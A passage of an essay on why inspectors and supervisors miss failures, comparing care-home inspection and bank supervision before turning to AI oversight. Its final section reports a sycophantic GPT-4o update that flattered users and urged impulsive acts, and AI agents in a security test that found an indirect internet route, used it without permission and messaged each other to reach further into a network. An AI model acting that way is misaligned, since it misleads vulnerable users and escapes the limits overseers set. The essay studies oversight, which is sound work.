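| February 2010 | Accreditation due to expire | Two days | 44 of 44 |
| February 2013 | Accreditation due to expire | Two days | 44 of 44 |
| February 2016 | Accreditation due to expire | Two days | 44 of 44 |
| March 2017 | Problems found after a news story | Nearly two weeks | Failures serious enough for sanctions |

After the 2007 audit, the inspectors recommended revoking Oakden's accreditation, but their agency overruled them. The nurse advisers Oakden was required to appoint resigned within a month because they doubted it was willing to change. In 2010 the inspectors recommended two years' accreditation, and the agency granted three. Inspectors then visited only a few times a year. They sometimes noted problems with medicines or pain relief but still recorded that Oakden had met every outcome they assessed.

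South Australia's chief psychiatrist, Aaron Groves, investigated Oakden with three colleagues in 2017. They found that staff had repeatedly and unlawfully restrained residents, probably for convenience or as punishment. Staff also left distressed residents lying on the floor and called it "floor time". Some of the clinical records went back to 2005, and the investigators saw no appreciable change in the results of care over that period. So when Oakden went from meeting 18 outcomes to meeting 44 in eight months, it had probably improved its paperwork much more than its care. Groves and his colleagues thought Oakden had learned which documents inspectors expected and what staff should tell them.

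In early 2016, staff gave a resident, Bob Spriggs, ten times the prescribed dose of a medicine, and he went to hospital with unexplained bruises. In June his family complained to a state official who ran a visiting scheme for mental health patients, and then to the health network that managed Oakden. A federal inspector made an unannounced visit in November and found nothing wrong. In December the family met the network's chief executive, who asked Groves to investigate.

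Nobody told the federal regulators, who learned of the case from a television news story in January 2017. They took another six weeks to visit. This time two inspectors read incident reports and medication charts and found several problems. The long audit followed in March, and the state government closed the wards in June.

Many people inside Oakden already knew about the poor care. ICAC's *A Shameful Chapter in South Australia's History* reports that the state's anti-corruption commissioner later found maladministration by five people and by the public authority responsible. Civil Liberties Australia quotes his conclusion that nearly all the information about poor care stayed with the people who worked there.

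### Why the inspectors passed it

Carnell and Paterson blamed the standards for part of the failure. The outcome on leadership, for example, required only that a home had documented its vision, values and commitment to quality. No outcome dealt explicitly with restraint, although it was a well-known problem in the field. The reviewers also thought some inspectors lacked the skills or time to examine care closely.

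Homes knew when most full audits were coming. One care worker called the preparations the "pre-accreditation shuffle", in which managers painted the walls, put extra staff on duty for the day and filled gaps in the paperwork.

The accreditation cycle made things worse. In 2016 fewer than 2% of homes were accredited for any period other than three years. Carnell and Paterson examined 57 homes that had faced sanctions in the previous decade, and all but three had returned to the three-year cycle. More than 80% had done so faster than Oakden. The agency had therefore scrutinised Oakden for longer than it had most other sanctioned homes, and the reviewers blamed the design of the system more than the agency's handling of Oakden.

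The problem did not show in national results either. The share of homes meeting all 44 outcomes rose from 64% in 2000 to 92% in 2006 and 97.8% in 2015. An agency that judged itself by this figure would have believed its inspections were working very well while Oakden was passing them.

Supporters of lists and supporters of judgment can both cite this case as evidence. The outcomes were few and broad, as the Braithwaites had wanted, but many people told the reviewers that inspectors treated them as a box-ticking exercise. An inspector free and curious enough to follow up the repeated notes about medicines might have found the truth years earlier, and so might one who was required to compare a sample of medication charts with incident reports at every inspection. The 44 outcomes were too vague to require that check, and a two-day visit left inspectors little time to think of it themselves.

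Care companies argued that Oakden was too unusual to be a good guide to other homes. It was the only facility of its kind in the state, and it answered to two governments. Carnell and Paterson accepted that it was unusual but pointed out that most of its failures could happen in any home. They thought care in Australia was generally good, although they admitted the data were limited.

The Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence, examined the wider system from 2018. In its *Final Report* (2021), the two commissioners disagreed about why regulators had penalised fewer homes between 2009–10 and 2015–16. Tony Pagone thought the drop was consistent with homes needing less enforcement. Lynelle Briggs noted that regulators had also cut back sharply on audits and unannounced visits, while reports of assaults had increased. Her explanation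 fits Oakden better, since its quiet years fell in the same period. But even with their legal powers, the commissioners could not settle whether fewer penalties meant better care or weaker inspection.

### Bupa's homes

Bupa is the largest operator of nursing homes in Australia. By September 2019, inspectors had found that 45 of its 72 homes fell short of health and safety standards, according to *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019). They judged that residents were at serious risk in 22 homes, and 13 homes faced sanctions such as a ban on new residents.

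Bupa's home in South Hobart, Tasmania, shows how late such findings could come. Elizabeth Monks, a family doctor, started work there in January 2016 and looked after most of the residents. She sent Bupa written warnings in September 2016 and November 2017, according to HelloCare's *Bupa put profits before care, royal commission hears* (2019). She told the royal commission that people in the central office saw her as histrionic.

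Bupa ran three mock audits of the home within three years, and the home failed in some areas each time, according to Aged Care Guide's *ROYAL COMMISSION*. In 2017 the company flew in nurses from New Zealand and offered managers from the mainland 30% extra pay to move to Hobart for three months. That August the home passed an unannounced government visit. Bupa was also cutting nursing staff to save money.

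In October 2018 a government team spent four days in the home, interviewed 28 residents and read 34 residents' files. It found that the home met only 12 of the 44 outcomes. The inspectors passed the home on "planning and leadership" because the organisation had documented its vision and values and explained them in a handbook, according to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Decision not to re-accredit a residential service* (2019). A royal commission witness who advised the home after the sanctions said that poor leadership was one of its main problems.

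This was two years after the doctor's first written warning and 14 months after the home had passed. The earlier pass may have been correct. A former regional director told the royal commission that the emergency measures had worked, so care may have been adequate in August 2017 and got worse once the extra staff left. In that case, even a more skilful inspector could have passed the home. To recognise the risk, she would have needed to ask why the home depended on nurses from New Zealand, or to see the mock audits.

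Relatives said care improved only after the sanctions. Even then, the home met only 28 of 44 outcomes, according to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Site Audit Report* (2019), but the regulator still accredited it for six months from April 2019. Bethia Wilson, a former health complaints commissioner whom Bupa hired to consult residents and families, thought regulators had been "a bit slow to act". At the homes she visited, sanctions began only after the government announced the royal commission.

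Sheehy blames *responsive regulation*, which John Braithwaite and the law professor Ian Ayres popularised in the 1990s. Regulators start with persuasion and move on to penalties if a company doesn't improve. Sheehy argues that a very large company can ignore the warnings, because a regulator will hesitate to close homes that thousands of people depend on. Braithwaite himself called Australian enforcement "enfeebled". The original model included severe penalties, so Bupa's case may show what happens when a regulator uses the persuasion without the penalties. Either way, better inspection would have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

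### Checking the inspectors in the United States

US federal inspectors re-inspect a sample of the nursing homes that state inspectors have recently visited, and GAO auditors have studied the differences between their findings. These comparisons are better evidence of how often inspectors miss serious problems than scandals are, because nobody holds an inquiry into a home where routine inspection worked.

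Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, state inspectors missed at least one serious deficiency in 15% of the inspections that federal teams checked, according to McKnight's, a trade publication. In nine states the figure was above 25%. GAO's 2008 *Nursing Homes* update found that state inspectors missed less serious deficiencies in about 70% of the checks since 2002.

The 15% is a share of all the homes, including those that had no serious deficiencies to miss. If 30% of the homes had one, for example, state inspectors would have missed something serious in half of those. Federal inspectors can overlook things too, which would make the true rate higher. But some homes may have got worse between the two visits, which would make it lower.

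State inspectors reported serious deficiencies in about 6% of homes in one state and 54% in another, according to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005). Official results had improved considerably in five large states, but federal teams found that between 8% and 33% of the inspections they checked there had missed serious deficiencies, so some of the improvement probably came from inspectors reporting fewer deficiencies. GAO also warned that homes could hide problems because they could predict when inspectors would come, according to California Healthline's *Nursing Home Violations Often Underreported, GAO Report Finds*.

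All these inspectors used the same long list of federal requirements, so the checks cannot show whether a shorter list would have worked better.

Since 2008 the US government has also given each home a rating of one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing and measures such as how many residents have serious falls. The homes themselves supply much of the data on residents. *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) used hospital bills to identify about 150,000 falls that seriously injured residents, and found that homes had reported only about 58% of them. A family that compared homes by their recorded falls might therefore have chosen one that looked safer only because it kept poorer records.

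Homes once reported their own staffing levels too, but since 2018 the ratings have used payroll records. A home has other reasons to keep its payroll accurate, and an auditor can check it against wages paid. Similarly, an overseer of an AI company could prefer server logs to incident counts that staff compile.

### England's ratings

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which relies more openly on its inspectors' judgment, has also passed a dangerous provider. In 2017 it rated Whorlton Hall, a hospital in County Durham for people with learning disabilities and autism, as "good". In 2019 an undercover BBC reporter filmed staff there taunting and mistreating patients. A CQC inspector, Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, had recognised problems at the hospital in 2015, but the CQC never published his critical report. David Noble, who reviewed that decision for the CQC, called it a missed opportunity.

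In November 2023 the CQC began using a single assessment framework, with the same 34 "quality statements" for hospitals, family doctors and care homes. Inspectors scored the evidence for each statement from one to four, and a fixed method turned the scores into a rating. Meehl's research on prediction broadly supports combining scores by formula. But the CQC could combine new scores with results from inspections several years earlier, so a recent rating might rest partly on old evidence.

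The government soon asked Penny Dash, who chaired a health service board in London, to review the CQC. In *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*, Dash (2024) found "significant failings" and concluded that the CQC had become worse at identifying poor performance. Her interim findings had already led the health secretary, Streeting (2024), to call the CQC "not fit for purpose". Mike Richards, the former chief inspector of hospitals, agreed with her in a second review. In conclusions published by CQC (2024), he reported that some providers had waited years for another inspection. Providers rated "requires improvement" could not earn a better rating until inspectors returned.

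The CQC reorganised its staff and introduced a new computer system at about the same time as the framework, so their effects are hard to separate. However, the framework cannot explain most of the fall in inspections, because the CQC did not start using it until the last weeks of 2023 and carried out fewer than half as many inspections that year as in 2019. It had suspended routine inspections during the pandemic and never returned to its earlier pace.

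Staffing probably did more harm. The reorganisation had moved inspectors out of specialist teams, and the health department said in July 2024 that one care-home inspector had never met a person with dementia. The computer system then slowed inspectors down and frustrated providers who had to use it. The framework's main fault was that it made ratings harder to understand and gave inspectors less guidance on what good care looked like in each kind of service.

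The CQC accepted the main recommendations and promised at least three chief inspectors with expertise in particular services. It appointed four in 2025, including one for mental health. In October 2025 it proposed replacing the single framework with separate ones for different services and bringing back written descriptions of each rating. These changes would return much of the decision to specialist inspectors and give them clearer guidance. They will not help homes that are not inspected, and in 2026 Local Government Lawyer was still reporting that thousands of care homes lacked an up-to-date inspection.

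### Who noticed first

A family raised the alarm at Oakden, a doctor and the company's own auditors did so at South Hobart, and an inspector and later a reporter did so at Whorlton Hall. Most of them had spent far longer in the facility than an inspection team usually does, or knew one resident very well. This short list must leave out some failures that never became scandals because routine inspectors caught them early. But the American checks, which don't depend on scandals, also show that routine inspectors miss a good deal.

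Complaints also have weaknesses. Residents with severe dementia may be unable to complain, and some have no family to do it for them. The Spriggs family complained to state officials, who did not pass the information to the federal regulator. Monks complained to Bupa, which had the most to lose by believing her.

Carnell and Paterson's main recommendation was unannounced visits, which the government adopted on the day it released their report, according to CPSA's *Oakden Aged Care Review* (2017). Surprise prevents a home from bringing in extra staff for the day, but Oakden passed an unannounced visit in November 2016 and South Hobart passed one in August 2017. In the visits that exposed these homes, inspectors also stayed longer, or read medication charts and spoke to many residents. The inspectors who returned to Oakden in 2017 had the advantage of already knowing that something was wrong.

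Ron Paterson later told the royal commission, after hearing evidence about another home, that regulators had shown "a total lack of curiosity". Braithwaite wanted inspectors to act like detectives, seeking out complainants, advocates and regular visitors before assessing the overall risk. This is an argument for judgment, because an inspector needs freedom to spend a day on one family's story, and a list can't specify in advance which story she should believe.

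Yet several of the proposed reforms were precise rules. Carnell and Paterson wanted unannounced audits to last at least two days, and inspectors to seek the views of 20% of residents or their representatives instead of 10%. The government had not adopted the 20% figure by the time the royal commission reported, and one witness considered it too "prescriptive". The objection seems weak, because an interview quota only stops inspectors from spending the whole visit with managers and documents, and they can still ask whatever they like.

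Such rules could also help an overseer of AI companies. They could require a company to hand over complete incident records, let her choose which staff to interview in private, and give staff a way to contact her without going through their managers. An auditor could easily check whether the company had complied, but the overseer would still have to decide which warnings to pursue.

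## Does judgment hold under pressure? Principles-based financial regulation

Bank supervisors are better placed than care-home inspectors to follow up a warning. They deal with the same banks all year, can demand confidential records, and can legally compel a bank to change. Yet supervisors with these advantages were overseeing Northern Rock when it collapsed in Britain in 2007 and Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in California in 2023.

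Northern Rock's regulator was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which oversaw most of Britain's financial industry until 2013. The FSA was the best-known advocate of *principles-based regulation*, which gives broad duties priority over detailed rules.

### Eleven principles and thousands of pages

The FSA's handbook contained 11 general principles, which required firms, for example, to treat their customers fairly and conduct their business with due care and diligence. But it also contained several thousand pages of detailed rules and guidance, partly because Britain had to apply European Union law.

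The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling unsuitable financial products. It expected principles to last longer as markets changed, and to be easier for senior managers to understand. It also thought a very long rulebook encouraged firms to follow the wording and forget the purpose.

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) illustrates the choice between detailed rules and broad principles with a requirement that brokers carry out customers' orders promptly. A deadline of one business day for any order of under 10,000 securities is easy to check. But some customers would do better if the broker spread a purchase over several days, and a broker could escape the deadline by combining small orders into a large one. "Treat customers fairly" avoids both problems, but firms can predict what it requires only if they and the regulator agree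 on what is fair.

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, concludes that regulators need both detailed rules and broad principles. She argues that, contrary to the common view, more detail does not always bring more certainty, because very detailed rules start to contradict each other.

Her best example of what a principle can do involves five Citigroup traders in London. They developed a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The program sent orders for more bonds than existed and forced at least one market to close. No rule prohibited this strategy because nobody had foreseen it. The FSA could still punish Citigroup under its principles, but only after the trades had happened. It fined the bank £4 million for breaching two principles and made it give up its profit of almost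 £10 million.

### What supervisors were meant to do

Black distinguishes four forms of principles-based regulation. In the *formal* kind, the rulebook contains principles. In the *substantive* kind, whatever the rulebook contains, supervisors discuss the purpose of each requirement with firms, adjust penalties to a firm's attitude, look at results, leave firms to work out the details, and examine how well firms control themselves. *Full* principles-based regulation combines the two. It becomes *polycentric* when others, such as trade associations and consultants, help decide what the principles mean. In a 2010 paper she rearranged these forms by whether they are formal or substantive and whether they operate between a regulator and a firm or across a network of regulators.

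Regulators can supervise by principles even when the law doesn't require it. The Canadian province of British Columbia passed a securities law based on principles in 2004 but never brought it into force, and its regulator changed how it supervised firms anyway. A regulator can also adopt broad principles while its staff continue to supervise by checklist.

The FSA came closest to the full form when it supervised sales to ordinary customers. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme required firms to demonstrate six outcomes, such as suitable advice, at every stage from designing a product to handling complaints. Firms had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. Some firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that their products were suitable. The FSA rejected this because a customer who doesn't understand a product may be happy with one that is wrong for her.

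### Seven paradoxes

Black also identified seven paradoxes, most of them ways in which principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters want.

The first is that a vague principle can acquire a precise meaning that nobody has written down. The rules of London's junior stock market did not specify how many shares a new company must offer to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10%, and regular advisers knew this. The second is that principles are supposed to make a firm's duties easier to understand, yet the FSA explained its principles in so many speeches and documents that compliance staff searched each new one for hints.

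Three more concern how firms respond. Firms may be so unsure what the regulator will accept that they give up their freedom and copy each other's cautious systems, often with help from the same consultants. Their compliance departments have to make harder judgments, which can give a strong department more influence but overwhelm a weak one. Principles should encourage staff to ask what is right, but uncertainty can lead them to treat a breach as another business risk and ask whether they will get away with it.

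Penalties create another paradox. Firms will ignore a principle if the regulator never punishes breaches of it, but they will demand detailed rules to protect themselves if it punishes every honest mistake. Finally, principles can help a regulator and a firm trust each other, but the system needs a good deal of trust before it can work.

Black thinks detailed rules suffer from many of the same problems. But the last paradox makes principles risky for an industry that has strong reasons to mislead its regulator. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, later said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

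### How the FSA supervised Northern Rock

Northern Rock had become Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It paid for its growth mainly by borrowing in financial markets, while most banks relied more on customers' savings. When market funding dried up in August 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

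The FSA's internal auditors then examined how their colleagues had supervised the bank from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. Supervisors were supposed to keep in "close and continuous" contact with it and regularly reassess its risks. Moore (2008) reports in *The blame game* that they held eight meetings with the bank in that period. There were none in 2005 and one in 2006. Five of the seven in 2007 took place on a single day, and two were telephone calls. Moore puts the comparable average for the five largest retail banks at 43 meetings.

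A department that mainly supervised insurance companies was responsible for Northern Rock until June 2006, followed by a team whose only other major firm was an insurer. By the time a team that supervised similar banks took over in February 2007, Northern Rock had already built its business on market borrowing. Three heads of department were responsible for it during the period, and none of them met the bank, according to the Birmingham Post.

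The auditors could not fully reconstruct what had happened because supervisors had not kept formal records of key meetings before a major review of the bank in February 2006. Pollock reports in *FSA's many failings* (2008) that the auditors found agendas for five of the 2007 meetings but a typed record of only part of one. The supervisory team also failed to enter the bank's growing risks in the FSA's database, where they might have prompted questions from senior staff.

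The FSA missed other chances. At the 2006 review, the supervisory team suggested examining Northern Rock again in two years, but managers chose three. The FSA did not require supervisors to give the review panel a detailed financial analysis, which might have shown how heavily the bank depended on market borrowing. The bank was also the only firm in the FSA's "high impact" category without a programme for reducing its risks. Later, the bank's own crisis planning revealed weaknesses, but supervisors did not pursue them rigorously with its managers.

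The FSA had meanwhile cut 20 staff in four years from the department that oversaw big banks, although the department's workload had grown. It believed it needed fewer but better supervisors. Its auditors were concerned that basic work, such as checking whether banks could get enough cash in a crisis, had been "squeezed out".

A very short checklist would have exposed much of this. Someone could have asked whether the head of department had met the bank, whether the team had written up its meetings and whether anyone had analysed where the bank got its money. The FSA's remedies included several rules of this kind for its own staff, such as minimum staffing for each large firm, yearly reviews and six-monthly checks on supervisors.

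### Did the principles fail?

The FSA said its principles were sound and its supervisors had applied them badly. It called its supervision of Northern Rock an extreme case that did not reflect its general practice. Its board added that even acceptable supervision might not have saved the bank. This is plausible, because supervisors might have demanded changes too late or the bank's directors might have resisted, but a regulator would also want to believe this about its own method.

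Others were less forgiving. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, blamed the bank's directors first, for a "reckless" business model, but concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. In a cable, US Embassy London's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), American diplomats reported that British bankers they spoke to also saw a wider failure, because the FSA's system had not moved the bank into a riskier category as it grew. After the much larger Royal Bank of Scotland also needed a government rescue, the FSA acknowledged flaws in how it supervised banks in general, which makes it hard to dismiss Northern Rock as the fault of one neglectful team.

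Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, thought the problem was a belief that markets correct themselves and that a bank's managers know best how to run it. Supervisors checked that a bank had the right procedures and reporting lines, but did not question its business strategy. Politicians reinforced this approach. Turner said that nobody pressed the FSA to look harder at business models, and that the usual request was "Can you not make your regulation a bit more light touch?"

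The FSA, a regulator famous for judgment, had mostly been checking whether banks had systems on paper. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, says the FSA's problem was arguably that it was "not principles based enough". It had questioned firms closely about how they treated ordinary customers, but did not question large banks in the same way about their safety. It used its principles mainly when considering penalties, not to decide which risks supervisors should examine.

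Black also explains why the FSA was tougher on retail sales. Customers who had bought unsuitable products were voters, and firms could not easily move that business abroad. Large international banks could threaten to leave London for New York, and politicians were using light regulation to attract them.

The Canadian law professor Cristie Ford made a related argument in 2010 that principles-based regulation could still work after the financial crisis, but only if regulators had enough staff, information and expertise to stand up to the industry. They also had to understand how complex finance had become and listen to people outside the industry.

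These defences are persuasive about the cause, because one regulator with one set of principles behaved very differently in two markets, and the wording of the principles cannot explain the difference. They are less useful for defending principles-based regulation itself. If it works only when the regulator is well staffed and politicians leave it alone, a government should ask how often that will be true. The FSA's record with retail customers was also mixed. British banks eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation for wrongly sold payment protection insurance, although they had sold many of those policies before Treating Customers Fairly began.

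### Detailed capital rules failed too

Banks also had to follow the Basel rules, a detailed, numerical international standard for how much *capital* they must have. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. In *Banking Crisis* (2009), the Treasury Committee concluded that the rules had not prevented the crisis and had arguably made it worse by distracting leading experts.

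In June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own risk models under the new capital rules. Mortgages counted as fairly safe, so the bank appeared to have more capital than it needed, and in July it announced a higher dividend. Within weeks it was running out of cash. The rules measured whether the bank could absorb losses on its loans, but its immediate problem was that nobody would lend to it.

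The committee's answer was to add a simpler rule, a limit on a bank's total borrowing relative to its capital. It also wanted supervisors to have less discretion over capital requirements. Black wrote of the same crisis that every regulatory technique had failed at least once. The crisis therefore doesn't clearly favour either rules or principles, but it counts against the idea that precise rules would have been safe where principles were not.

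### What examiners found at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, while customers who were short of cash began withdrawing their deposits. Most deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

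The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own performance in April. Michael Barr, its head of bank supervision, ordered the review, and staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in less than seven weeks, with access to internal messages and records. They warned in the *Preface* (Federal Reserve, 2023) that they had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer investigation might reach different conclusions.

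Examiners had issued 54 findings to the bank and its parent company since 2019. US supervisors call these findings "matters requiring attention" and use them to tell a bank to fix a problem. At the end of 2022, 31 were still open, about three times the average for similar banks.

But according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners also rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly observing weaknesses in how it managed risk. They rated its *liquidity*, its ability to pay out cash when customers want it, as strong throughout that period.

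In one letter to the bank, examiners criticised basic parts of its credit-risk management, noted continuing weaknesses in its technology and described its managers as "reactive". But they also wrote that managers had shown "the ability and the willingness" to deal with supervisors' concerns. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that the problems could have led examiners to consider a lower rating. The examiners had discretion and a long relationship with the bank, and they gave its managers the benefit of the doubt.

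The ratings finally fell in August 2022, and that month supervisors told the bank they would take a confidential enforcement action against it. JD Supra reports that they were still finalising this, and a lower rating for interest-rate risk, when the bank failed seven months later. The bank had meanwhile changed the assumptions in its own risk model, which made its exposure to interest rates look smaller without reducing it. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, found that supervisors had not adapted their approach as the bank grew larger and more complex.

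In January 2023, two months before withdrawals caused the bank to fail, senior supervisors met to discuss its ratings. Notes quoted in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* record that the group had no concerns about the planned ratings, and that the liquidity rating might go up or down depending on withdrawals.

### Why they were slow

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* lists several reasons for the delay. Tougher standards for larger banks took effect too late for a bank growing so fast. The supervisory team had too few resources. Supervisors also kept seeking consensus and collecting evidence while the bank's condition worsened.

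The review's most disputed explanation is political. Before 2021 the Federal Reserve's leaders wanted supervision to burden banks less. The reviewers concluded that this had put a heavier burden of proof on supervisors and made them less assertive. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also "the most nebulous". A change in atmosphere is hard to document, and Barr, a Democratic appointee, was criticising his Republican predecessor's policy. But this kind of pressure works partly because nobody has to put it in writing, and Turner had described similar pressure in London.

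By contrast, a witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners issued many findings but did not rank them or focus them on the financial risks that destroyed the bank. He said supervisors also failed to enforce liquidity and risk-management standards that they knew the bank was breaking. He criticised the ratings as so subjective that they often bore no relation to the bank's actual risks.

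Both accounts can be right. A supervisor who is reluctant to confront a profitable bank may find it easier to issue another finding about its procedures than to tell it to sell its bonds at a loss. The 31 open findings are consistent with both accounts. They show that examiners were paying attention, but the board could reasonably have wondered which findings mattered most.

The United States already had a rule to force supervisors to act. Since the early 1990s, regulators have had to intervene when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Silicon Valley Bank stayed above those levels until it failed, because accounting rules let it leave most of its bond losses out of its capital. As with Northern Rock, the bank met a precise requirement that measured the wrong thing. A rule that triggered a full examination whenever a bank doubled in size would have worked better here, although it would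 have been harder to think of in 2019.

### Britain tries judgment again

Britain responded to the crisis by asking its supervisors to use more judgment and be more sceptical. The FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%. It also began to interview candidates for senior jobs in banks, after previously checking them for little more than criminal convictions. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates and rejected 25. Important supervisory meetings did not count unless staff from its risk division attended.

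In 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two regulators. One of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, is part of the Bank of England and supervises the safety of banks and insurers. It describes its approach as judgment-based and forward-looking, which means supervisors can act before a bank has broken a rule if they think something may go wrong. No large British bank has collapsed since, but banks also have to hold far more capital and cash than in 2007, so supervision cannot be the only reason.

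The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects customers, returned to broad principles in 2023 with its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". More specific rules cover products, price, communication and support, and long guidance explains them. The Duty is clearly a successor to Treating Customers Fairly, and Black would have predicted firms' complaints that they are unsure what counts as enough and so produce a lot of paperwork to prove they thought about it.

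Political pressure has also returned. Since 2023 both regulators have had a secondary legal duty to support the growth and competitiveness of the British economy. In 2025 the government asked the Financial Conduct Authority to address complaints that the Consumer Duty was affecting firms that deal only with other professionals. Neither step prevents a supervisor from challenging a dangerous bank. But before 2007 the FSA was reluctant to question large banks because of the argument that doing so would harm London's competitiveness, and banks that make this argument today can cite the 2023 duty.

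### The American turn away from process

US regulators drew nearly the opposite lesson from Silicon Valley Bank once their leadership changed. Michelle Bowman, who took over the Federal Reserve's bank supervision in June 2025, told examiners that autumn to concentrate on *material financial risks*, those that could seriously damage a bank's finances, and not to let procedures and documents distract them. In October 2025, two other federal bank regulators proposed limiting formal findings mostly to practices that had materially harmed a bank's financial condition or could do so. Examiners could still make informal suggestions about lesser problems.

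Supporters of a higher threshold can point to the 31 open findings. If examiners had written three letters about interest rates and uninsured deposits, instead of dozens on a wide range of issues, the bank's directors might have understood the danger and senior supervisors might have noticed that nothing was changing. Critics of long catalogues make the same argument. A higher threshold also protects banks from examiners who demand paperwork because it is easy to check.

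Barr, still a governor of the Federal Reserve, publicly opposed the new direction. He warned that narrower definitions and fewer examiners would make it harder to act before a bank had built up too much risk. At the time, the Federal Reserve was planning to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30%.

I think the new policy targets the right risks but sets the wrong burden of proof. The risks that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank were financial, so examiners who followed the policy would have been looking in the right place. In 2021, however, the bank was profitable and its bonds had not yet lost much value. Examiners could see then that it managed its risks badly, but a bank's lawyers would call that a process problem. The section 404 audits also suggest that bad management is a warning sign, since company-wide weaknesses were the ones that predicted fraud. An examiner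 who has to show likely financial harm before she can insist on a change may have to wait until the harm is close. The proposal lets her consider "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, and much will depend on whether her superiors think a sharp rise in interest rates is one.

### What supervisors lacked

Both banks failed even though their supervisors had access. Northern Rock's supervisors could have asked it for almost anything, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had already found many of its weaknesses. These failures are evidence against the idea that access alone will make oversight of AI companies work.

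Part of the problem was that Northern Rock's supervisors mainly knew insurance and did not fully understand what "close and continuous" supervision involved. More staff without the right skills would not have been enough, because someone had to recognise that heavy borrowing from markets made the bank unlike its competitors. A regulator is more likely to notice such differences if specialists look at several similar firms together, as the FSA belatedly had them do.

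Supervisors had the legal authority to act but were slow to use it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted forcefully enough in time. The Federal Reserve cited that finding again in its 2023 review, so the problem remained twelve years after it was identified. Evaluators embedded at AI companies do not have the legal authority that bank supervisors had.

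Barr's remedy was to encourage supervisors to act under uncertainty, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. Its success depends on whether their superiors and politicians will support a supervisor who acts early and turns out to be wrong. If she forces a healthy bank to sell bonds at a loss, the bank will complain immediately and can show how much it lost, but if she prevents a collapse, nobody can be sure there would have been one. A regulator can resist some of this pressure if it has secure funding and leaders whom a minister cannot easily dismiss, but the FSA was also formally independent.

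The easiest protection is for supervisors to write down their reasons. If they had recorded in 2006 why Northern Rock could safely wait three years for its next review, a colleague could have challenged the decision when the bank's borrowing grew. Records alone are not enough, as the well-documented findings at Silicon Valley Bank show. They would be more useful if supervisors also stated what they expect to happen, what evidence would change their minds, and the date by which they will act if the bank has not. Anyone can check whether that date has passed, although the first two items require judgment.

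## What has caught dangerous AI behaviour so far

OpenAI had early warnings of two well-documented failures, in April 2025 and July 2026, but carried on both times. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners similarly kept recording weaknesses without lowering the bank's ratings. Anthropic had almost no warning of four of its own incidents, which it found weeks or months later by searching old records.

### GPT-4o

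On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such responses could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

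OpenAI's tests of the update's abilities, behaviour and safety generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the OpenAI experts who talked to the model, in what staff call "vibe checks", said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related subjects.

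OpenAI went ahead with the new version of the model because its numbers were good, despite a vague unease about it. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from users' reactions and OpenAI's own data. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI thinks a combination of changes may have made the model sycophantic. It had tested several of them separately, and each had looked beneficial.

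Experts can notice problems that tests miss. It is less clear whether a company should hold back a release whenever an expert is uneasy, because OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they are uneasy about most updates, a manager can learn very little from their unease. To remedy the problem, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was an expert's impression.

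### The alert on 27 June

The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face were much more specific. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test machines had no direct route to the internet, but the agents found an indirect one.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that agents had used the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using an internal server to pass messages and reach further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

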